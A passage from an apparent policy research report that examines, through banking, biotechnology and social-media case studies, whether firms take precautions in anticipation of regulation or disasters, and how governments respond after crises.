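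Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the 2007–2008 crisis, which suggests that they had not learned from the first. For each percentage point a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost about an extra two-thirds of a point a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank that had done one standard deviation worse in 1998 was 5 percentage points more likely to fail in the later crisis, when the average chance of failure was 7.5 percent. The banks that did badly both times tended to rely on short-term borrowing, to hold little capital and to have grown fast.

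It made no difference whether the same chief executive was still in charge. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman in both periods, said in March 2008, six months before it failed, "We learned a ton in '98." A few firms may have learned from 1998. A Goldman Sachs executive who remembered that year got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods, so that the firm would depend less on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight. This anticipatory adjustment lowered the danger, and its motive was fear of another panic.

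Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that banks may have kept their risky business because it was profitable. If the profits of the good years exceeded the expected cost of failing, a bank's owners could have fully understood the risk and chosen to take it.

### Did bankers count on a rescue?

The two rival explanations for what the banks did are that they failed to see the danger, or that they saw it and expected the government to cover their losses.

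Expecting a rescue can make a bad gamble profitable for a bank's owners, as an invented example shows. A bank has $3 billion of its owners' money and $97 billion of borrowed money. It can buy mortgage securities that will earn an extra $1 billion in nineteen years out of twenty and lose $30 billion in the twentieth. On average, the purchase loses $550 million a year. But the owners can lose only their $3 billion, so they gain about $800 million a year on average, and the lenders bear the other $27 billion of any loss. Lenders who understood this would charge about $1.35 billion a year more in interest, and the bank would drop the idea. But if they expect a government to repay them, they will not charge more, and the bank will go ahead.

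This is the judgment-proof problem with the government added as a party that covers losses. It arises even if a bank's owners expect no help for themselves, as long as their lenders expect it, and lenders had good grounds to. The authorities protected the creditors of Bear Stearns in March 2008, and later those of AIG and Citigroup. They let Lehman fail, and the panic that followed suggests that many lenders had expected a rescue.

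The studies of homes and bank shares both support the first explanation. Traders could not expect a government to cover losses on their second homes. Shareholders, unlike depositors and other creditors, usually lose heavily even when a government saves their bank, so they had little reason to be calm. They may have overestimated how generous a rescue would be to them, though, which would also have led them to pay too much.

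The 1998 comparison contains the only direct test of the second explanation. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that a bank's losses in 1998 predicted its later losses only in the larger half of their sample. This is weak evidence that banks counted on their size to save them, because the larger half included banks with little more than $2 billion in assets, which no government considers too big to fail. The pattern was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion. The researchers suggest that a large bank's business may be harder to change.

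Both explanations are probably true of different people. Bankers mostly did not see how bad a crash would be, and lenders who expected to get their money back did not check closely enough to correct them. Cheap borrowing then made the mistake much larger.

Fear of regulation plays little part in either explanation. Bankers who did not foresee a crash had no reason to think about the rules that would follow it, but those who expected a rescue did, because a rescued bank stays in business and has to follow whatever Congress passes next. The closest example of such thinking in the executives' accounts is Prince's question to Paulson, which was a request for a rule.

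### The Dodd-Frank Act and the failures of 2023

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required many private derivatives to pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and collects collateral from both, so that one firm's failure is less likely to bring down others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* describes this as remaking the market to resemble the regulated exchanges, which is roughly what dealers had resisted in the 1990s. The Act also barred banks from most speculation with their own money, and it required closer supervision of those with more than $50 billion in assets and regular tests of whether they could survive a recession.

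For a bank in 2005, this law was a minor threat compared with the crash itself, in which it would lose half or more of its share value. The rules were strict and expensive, but they closed no major line of business, and American banks made record profits of about $237 billion in 2018.

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face closer supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had asked for a higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told the Senate in 2015 that the bank's business was low-risk and that the rules would take time and money it could better spend on lending.

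At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, much of it in long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. The government guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks, including those above the insurance limit, but their shareholders lost nearly everything.

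In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules and more hesitant supervision had contributed. Barney Frank, for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, had supported a higher threshold and denied that raising it had caused the failures. He had joined Signature's board after leaving Congress. The stress tests of the time would also have missed the problem, because they assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis. Congress passed no major banking law in the next two years.

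Silicon Valley Bank's managers must have known that regulation could follow a crisis, since they had spent years lobbying about the last round, but this did not make them careful. According to the Federal Reserve's review, when the bank's own model showed in 2022 that rising interest rates would push it past its risk limits, the bank changed the model's assumptions and kept the bonds.

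## Company and scientific records: biotechnology

In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared a disaster, though none had happened. People who hope that an industry can restrain itself have cited them ever since. But most of these biologists worked at universities, and the companies that later sold products made with the same techniques behaved differently.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

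Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. Berg later told Discover that he was annoyed at first and told Pollack to go to hell. He then decided that he could not be sure the experiment was safe, and postponed it.

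By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier method, and biologists who had given little thought to the risks were asking Berg for materials. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disagreed with it.

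In February 1975 about 150 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Only about half a dozen of them worked for companies or company-funded institutes. The participants voted for a statement that let the work go ahead with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

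### Fear of the hazard and fear of regulation

Berg and Maxine Singer, who also helped to organise the meeting, wrote twenty years later that the main motive was to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment. They had an interest in remembering it that way, but the order of events supports their account. Berg put off his experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it and no legislator was interested. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), his student Janet Mertz, who was to carry it out, did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

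Fear of outside control came later. Before the 1974 letter, an article in *Science* had warned that research might suffer if the public came to doubt scientists' sense of responsibility. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the recommendations would become legislation. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could have the final say over laboratory rules.

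Fredrickson (1991), who was director of the NIH when it issued the guidelines, drew on the conference's tape recordings in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In his account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists resolve to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers spent that night writing a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. Fear of regulators and lawsuits therefore helped a quarrelling conference to agree, but the pause had begun seven months earlier.

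The scientists' restraint did not stop politicians from intervening. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the more hazardous experiments for three months. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, voluntary restraint leaves people with less reason to campaign for a law. Here it also made them aware of an issue to campaign about. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a "silly emotional response".

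Berg disagreed in a set of interviews, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (2000). He believed that Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, would have raised the alarm anyway, and that acting first made the group's warnings less persuasive. Congress passed none of the bills, but scientists had lobbied hard against them, and by 1978 hundreds of experiments had done no apparent harm.

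Bacteria with added genes turned out to be weaker than ordinary ones, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. The precautions probably prevented few disasters, if any, though Berg thought they got biologists to give up bad habits such as sucking up cultures by mouth. Asilomar is good evidence that people will sometimes take burdensome precautions before a disaster, but it provides little evidence about whether such precautions work.

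### Companies outside the guidelines

The guidelines bound only researchers who received federal money. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that most companies had chosen to follow them. But a later history, the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. The earlier account is probably more accurate, since historians of the industry also describe the companies as not bound by the federal rules.

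Towns and cities could still regulate companies, which chose their sites with this in mind. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of the industry around Boston, recounts that Genentech, a California company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because people were marching against cloning in Berkeley. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. Biogen spread its laboratories over several countries so that no single government could stop its work. All three companies anticipated regulation, but their choice of sites did not make the work safer.

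Biogen later changed its mind. In 1980 it wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noticed that Cambridge had already settled its dispute over recombinant DNA research, while neighbouring cities might still ban it. The Genetics Institute, a rival, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules on the research. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about the laboratory, the city refused a permit, and the company abandoned the site.

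In Cambridge, Biogen found that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance, and it helped officials write a new one. It accepted inspections and health monitoring, and promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. It refused a full permit review every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions of dollars. Biogen took on some real precautions in return for protection from a future ban, but they did not always work. In June 1982 a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the drains himself. The city still let Biogen build a larger plant.

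### Monsanto and the European moratorium

Monsanto, an American chemical company, asked for regulation of genetically modified crops before it had any to sell. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), in *Biotechnology Food*, report that four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to make the request. Like the airlines in the 1920s, they thought federal rules would reassure consumers. When the head of the Environmental Protection Agency doubted that it should regulate field trials, Monsanto's executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings.

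A Monsanto planning draft from October 1986 listed organised opposition from environmental groups and opportunism among politicians as major challenges, and proposed inviting critics to become regular advisers. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, expected persuasion to take at least ten years. The draft is better evidence of foresight than the executives' later recollections, because its authors did not yet know what would happen.

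Even then, the company did not always act on its forecast. It chose a hormone that makes cows give more milk as its first product because that was closest to ready. Some executives objected strongly, correctly predicting that tampering with a food for children would cause a national outcry.

Harbison retired in the early 1990s, and Robert Shapiro took over the biotechnology strategy. Shapiro believed that science had settled the safety question, and he dropped the slow approach. In May 1992 the government announced the policy the industry now wanted, under which companies could sell modified foods without approval, compulsory tests or labels. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had objected that new genes might produce unexpected toxins.

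The first large shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. Many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. Activists tore up trial fields, and supermarkets dropped modified ingredients. From October 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops, and in June 1999 several governments announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This de facto moratorium lasted until May 2004. Monsanto suffered this backlash even though nobody had shown that a modified food had made anyone ill, and partly because of the beef industry's catastrophe.

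Monsanto had foreseen some of this. Harbison's team knew that Europeans distrusted modified food, and it had begun to turn towards Asia and Africa. Shapiro's team inherited the warning but thought the critics were wrong about the science. In autumn 1999 Shapiro conceded at a Greenpeace conference that the company had been guilty of "condescension or indeed arrogance".

Much of this story comes from former executives who had lost the argument inside Monsanto and had a motive in 2001 to say their plan would have worked. Jeremy Rifkin, a leading opponent, partly agreed, saying that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder to rally people. But he had campaigned against the milk hormone in the 1980s, when Monsanto was still trying to win over its critics, so a patient approach might have failed too.

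### Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus to carry them. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave such a virus to Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder that he was controlling with diet and drugs. He died four days later.

Two earlier patients had reacted badly, and the FDA charged that the researchers neither stopped the trial nor notified the agency promptly. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient’s Death*, they had also removed from the consent form any mention of monkeys that had died after higher doses of a similar treatment. The trial's director, James Wilson, replied that his team had sent the FDA full data on liver damage months before. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt. suspends U. gene therapy research* (2000)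 lists further charges, including that at least one patient had been ineligible. The university's institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death.

As with vinyl chloride, the people who knew the bad news reported it late or incompletely. The FDA could have stopped the trial if it had known more, so fear of the regulator may have encouraged them to keep quiet, but haste or carelessness would also explain the lapses.

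In January 2000 the FDA suspended all the institute's human trials, and the university later closed the programme. Officials then found that researchers elsewhere had been just as lax, promptly telling the NIH about only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials with the same type of virus. The government did not ban gene therapy, but it demanded closer monitoring of every trial, and many investors left the field. The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017. Gelsinger's death explains only part of that delay, because the methods of 1999 did not work well, and several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia.

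### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. The piece could not have harmed anyone, but the delivery showed that a supplier might unknowingly help a terrorist.

In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to vet their customers and check every gene order against a database of dangerous pathogens. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) names them as Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. By their own estimate, they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government published draft guidance on screening the same week and the final version in 2010,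 so the companies acted ahead of a disaster and at the same time as a regulator.

Screening is the clearest case in biotechnology of companies taking care before any harm occurred. It costs little compared with abandoning a product, and one attack with a virus ordered by mail could have ruined all the companies.

The agreement has gaps. A group of mostly German firms wrote a separate code in 2009, and many smaller suppliers joined neither. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), but tested companies only when they joined. In 2023 researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36, including consortium members, shipped them. Firms do fix faults that others point out. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*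 describes a separate study in which developers improved their screening software until it missed only about 3 percent of problematic sequences.

Many companies want a law requiring screening because firms that do not screen can free-ride on those that do. In February 2026, *Competitive Compliance*, from the American think tank AEI, still described screening in the United States as voluntary. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump issued an order that restricted risky virus research and directed officials to replace that policy. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

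### Reputation and revenue

The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had reputations to protect and almost no sales to lose. They all stopped at once, so nobody fell behind, and the NIH could later withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules. Companies did not depend on NIH grants, and delay cost them revenue.

Support weakened even among the scientists as the costs became clear. At Asilomar, Watson called for an end to the moratorium. He said the scientists had exaggerated the danger, but Berg suspected Watson had also worked out what secure laboratories would cost Cold Spring Harbor and how far it would fall behind without them. Wilson, a university scientist with a great reputation at stake, had also founded Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. He denied that money had affected the trial.

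Companies took precautions when these cost little, as with DNA screening, or gave them a secure permit, as in Cambridge. Monsanto's plan required ten years of patience, and the company abandoned it after about five. Boyer signed the 1974 letter as a professor. In 1982 a lawyer for Genentech complained to *The New York Times* about "Draconian regulatory measures", though by then Boyer and his colleagues also had good evidence that the danger was small.

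## Company and court records: social media

AI executives sometimes compare their industry to social media, which has had no single disaster like the Bhopal gas leak. Critics blame the platforms for teenage depression, foreign interference in elections and mass violence in Myanmar. Most of this harm built up over years, and researchers still dispute how much of it the platforms caused. Studies of teenagers often find only a weak average link between heavy use and poor mental health, though the link may be much stronger for some children.

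Vinyl chloride also did its damage slowly, but the deaths in Louisville gave regulators an occasion to act. Social media has had no comparable event, so testing the deterrence claim is harder. The only way to tell whether a platform acted in anticipation is to compare the date of each change with the date of a particular bill, hearing or trial. Platforms also have much longer to see regulation coming, so their records should contain more forecasts of it. But slow regulation frightens firms less, because they keep profiting during the delay.

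Much of the evidence comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who in 2021 gave thousands of internal pages to Congress and The Wall Street Journal. More came out through lawsuits against the company, which renamed itself Meta that October. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of these documents, so they probably make the companies look worse than a random sample would.

### What the companies knew

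In 2015 David Madden, an entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site might play the role there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year the company had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook later hired dozens of Burmese speakers, removed the army chief's account and admitted that it had been too slow. Even if Facebook had foreseen the violence, it would have had little reason to expect a ban, because Myanmar's government was unlikely to punish it for spreading the army's propaganda and the victims could not vote in any country whose laws the company feared.

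Facebook's security staff noticed Russian activity on the site during the 2016 U.S. election campaign. In September 2017, the company disclosed that a Russian operation had bought about 3,000 ads for roughly $100,000. Fear of politicians did not always make the company more careful. According to people who later spoke to The Washington Post, the head of Facebook's Washington office warned in December 2016 that removing a set of fake-news pages would mostly affect conservatives, and the company left many of them up.

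A 2019 presentation to staff at Instagram, which Meta owns, reported that the app worsened body image for one teenage girl in three. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already worried about their bodies, and that on other problems more girls said Instagram helped than harmed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and an employee compared keeping quiet about the result to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says the method was flawed because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it.

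Some precautions would have reduced Meta's number of users. In 2019 its researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, to protect them from adult strangers. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta say its growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result. Meta did not make this change for all teenagers until 2024. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, saying there was demand for the filters and no data showing harm.

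Internal TikTok documents became public in 2024, when Kentucky's lawyers failed to redact them properly in a court filing. They show that TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in the company.

### Predictions of regulation

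In May 2018 Zuckerberg wrote to colleagues that there was a "non-trivial chance" that the government would force Facebook to give up Instagram within five to ten years. He suggested considering whether to separate it voluntarily, but the company instead tied its apps more closely together. He was worried about competition law, but the memo, which came out at a trial in 2025, shows that he thought about regulation years ahead. In November 2025 a judge rejected the government's case for a break-up.

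Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, linked regulation to harm more directly. In August 2021 he asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' well-being, partly because politicians in several countries were worried about young people's mental health. The company did not fund the request. Haugen's documents appeared in the press in September 2021.

The most detailed forecasts concern fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles based on internal Meta documents. Meta staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, while the company was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the higher legal risk. One document from November 2024 recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was impending. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was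 company policy and said the documents gave a selective view.

Governments wanted Meta to check the identity of every advertiser, according to another of the Reuters articles, carried by the trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Staff estimated that Meta could do this in any country within six weeks, and that doing it everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8 percent is $7.9 billion a year. One strategy paper described a worldwide requirement to verify advertisers as a "black swan", an improbable but catastrophic event.

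Meta feared a rule that would require this precaution. Taking it early would only have meant paying for it sooner, so the fear gave Meta a reason to delay. A ban after a catastrophe is a stronger threat because it destroys far more profit than the precaution would have cost. In November 2024, however, staff proposed that Meta voluntarily promise full verification so that it could negotiate better with lawmakers and set its own timetable. Meta's leaders postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, and the papers do not explain why.

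### Threats and responses

| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| October 2017: senators introduce the Honest Ads Act, on political advertising online | 2018: Facebook starts checking political advertisers' identities |
| April 2018: Congress questions Zuckerberg about the misuse of users' data | November 2018: Facebook announces an independent body to review its decisions on posts, later the Oversight Board |
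| March 2019: a gunman broadcasts his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook | Two weeks later: Zuckerberg calls for new internet rules |
| September 2021: the press publishes Haugen's documents | Same month: Facebook pauses its plan for an Instagram for children under 13 |
| January 2023: a House committee schedules a hearing with TikTok's chief executive | 1 March 2023: TikTok announces a one-hour default limit for teenagers |
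| July 2024: the Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act, 91 to 3 | September 2024: Instagram launches Teen Accounts |

The timing of these changes doesn't prove why the platforms made them, because companies prepare such changes for months and a hearing is nearly always coming up. Still, the platforms repeatedly acted when a specific threat was close and rarely took expensive precautions otherwise.

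The check on political advertisers was the most substantial early response. It required an identity document and a confirmed American address, and it stayed in place although Congress never passed the Honest Ads Act. It also put little revenue at risk, since Zuckerberg expected politicians' ads to bring in less than 0.5 percent of revenue in 2020, about a tenth of what Meta later thought it might lose by verifying all advertisers. Rob Leathern, who ran the project, told Reuters he had expected the company to extend the checks to other advertisers.

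The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it cannot order changes to the algorithms that determine what people see. In a 2019 article, Zuckerberg asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. None of these would have affected the features that plaintiffs later sued over, such as endless scrolling.

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' accounts private and restricted who could message them, the day before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 a group including a former Meta engineer tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings.

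The platforms also fought specific laws. In December 2022 NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Meta, Google and TikTok, sued to block a California law on the design of services for children, and it won a temporary order against the law in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. It now supports laws requiring app stores to check users' ages, which would put the duty on Apple and Google. This fits Laufer and colleagues' model, in which a firm has much less to fear from a rule that falls on another company.

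The threat a firm faces can also change direction. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and by then the politicians with the most power over the company thought it removed too much content.

### Can a credible threat make self-regulation work?

In *Can self-regulation save digital platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) examined self-regulation in the older industries of films, video games, radio and television advertising, and airline reservation systems. They concluded that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government regulation may work best, though they called their sample small and exploratory. Rival firms can agree on a common code when it is in their mutual interest.

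Hollywood began strictly enforcing its code on sex and violence in 1934, under pressure from Catholic boycotts and the prospect of official censorship. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films had no free-speech protection. It reversed that ruling in 1952, and the code lost much of its force over the next decade or so. Video-game companies introduced age ratings in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to legislate. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of such games to children, so some of the rules the industry had feared might not have survived in court. Evidently, a threat of regulation only has to look credible at the time for firms to act on it.

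The other examples are less encouraging. American and United, which owned the main airline reservation systems, listed their own flights first until the government imposed rules in 1984. Broadcasters had a voluntary code that limited advertising time, but dropped it in the early 1980s after the Justice Department challenged it under antitrust law.

In January 2021, *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now* (2021) urged technology companies to form a coalition immediately. A year later, *Pushing Social Media Platforms to Self-Regulate* (2022), by the same three scholars, suggested that federal incentives and liabilities might push the companies to act. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had already formed a forum in June 2017 to share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, while Germany was preparing heavy fines for platforms that left illegal posts online. Removing these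 videos cost the companies little because advertisers did not want to appear beside them.

Protecting teenagers is harder for social media platforms than for film studios. A studio can put an age rating on a violent film and still sell it to adults, but a platform sells its users' attention, so a real time limit directly reduces what it can sell. The threat of regulation in the United States was also weaker than it looked. Courts often blocked state laws on free-speech grounds, and Section 230, a 1996 law, protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users posted.

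The scam papers allow a closer test because Meta faced different threats in different countries. Regulators in Taiwan first asked it to verify financial advertisers and gave it more time, but it did not satisfy them. In 2024 they demanded that it verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied before the deadlines. The government says investment scam advertisements have since fallen by 96 percent, though it also introduced other measures. In Meta's own tests, verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29 percent where it was required.

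In Japan, where Meta feared a similar law, it removed many scam advertisements. But staff also worked out which search terms regulators were using in Meta's public advertising library and repeatedly cleared the results for those terms. Their stated aim was to make the problem "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone said this was not misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Japan did not require verification. In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist told colleagues that it contained no new commitments.

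These cases partly support Cusumano and colleagues. Meta acted when a threat was credible, but it took the full precaution only when the penalty exceeded the profit at stake. When it could satisfy a regulator more cheaply, it did. Even in Taiwan, some of the harm moved abroad because Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries.

### The under-16 bans

Australia announced in September 2024 that it would set a minimum age for social media, a week before Instagram launched Teen Accounts. Parliament passed the law that November, and since December 2025 platforms have had to keep out anyone under 16, a rule no other country had tried. A government can evidently impose a ban in response to a harm that has built up slowly, without waiting for a disaster, and Meta's new safeguards did not prevent this one.

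The ban has been less severe in practice. Its original maximum fine of A$49.5 million equalled about five hours of Meta's 2025 profit. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), a study published by the internet regulator in July 2026 found that more than eight in ten Australian teenagers were still using social media three months after the ban began, and attributed this to the companies' weak age checks. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another study, which found that 85 percent of children aged 12 to 15 were still using it after six months.

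On 6 December 2026 Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in Australia since the country's social media ban began (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). In November Australia's highest court heard a challenge to the law from the discussion site Reddit.

Britain announced in June 2026 that it would follow the Australian model and ban social media for under-16s. Its consultation had drawn more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents in it supported a ban (Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s*). The rules will apply from 26 May 2027, according to the UK government's *Childhood first* (2026), published on 7 December, a day before the government was due to lay the regulations before Parliament. The government expects the rules to cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat,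 X and several others, but not messaging apps. It also plans overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will be able to switch them off.

### The trials over harm to young users

American plaintiffs got around Section 230 partly by suing over how social media companies had designed their apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its apps, and in August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention. Investors seemed unconcerned by the New Mexico total of $942 million, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). That total was less than six days' profit for Meta, which made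 about $60 billion in 2025.

The states had more bargaining power together. Dozens of them had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to encourage compulsive use and misled the public about the risks. Their federal trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main terms, which were subject to court approval. Teenagers would have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. An independent auditor would check compliance. The settlement would also ban cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s, which Zuckerberg had declined to ban in 2020.

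Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, but it will pay $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. If they do, Meta will also cut its daily limit to one hour per app and lengthen the night block. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The contract addresses this free-riding problem by making the stricter limits depend on Meta's rivals joining.

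In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion because a jury found that it misled users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal. The case was not about harm to teenagers, but the penalty equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, far more than any fine it had expected for scam advertising.

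A second Los Angeles trial over harm to young users ended during jury selection, when Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs. The privacy group EPIC noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta's agreement with the states does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts.

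## What governments did after disasters

How much a firm should fear a ban after a disaster depends on how often governments impose one, how severe it is and how long it lasts. Scholars have more often repeated than tested the common view that public alarm about a technology leads to demands for intervention, and that policymakers typically respond with new rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) expresses this view.

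*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. Governments' responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. The editors chose cases in which some change followed, because they wanted to know how it came about, so the book cannot show how often crises lead to change. In their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced little regulation, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis.

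At an earlier conference, Wiener (2014), an editor of *Recalibrating Risk*, gave eight examples of how governments respond to disasters. They included replacing officials, requiring disclosure, raising penalties and paying for research, but not bans.

### Votes in Congress after five disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters make legislators more willing to regulate. He identified 15 votes, out of 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, that followed five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. He then compared each member's votes on those 15 with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

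Members of Congress were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to side with environmentalists on votes that followed a disaster. Kahn argues that committed environmentalists respond to disasters by proposing stricter measures, which moderates reject. The sponsors of the post-disaster measures had sided with environmentalists in 73 percent of their votes, compared with 57 percent for other sponsors. Once Kahn accounted for the sponsors' voting records, the drop in support almost disappeared. He concluded in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary from his university, that disasters "polarize the Congress".

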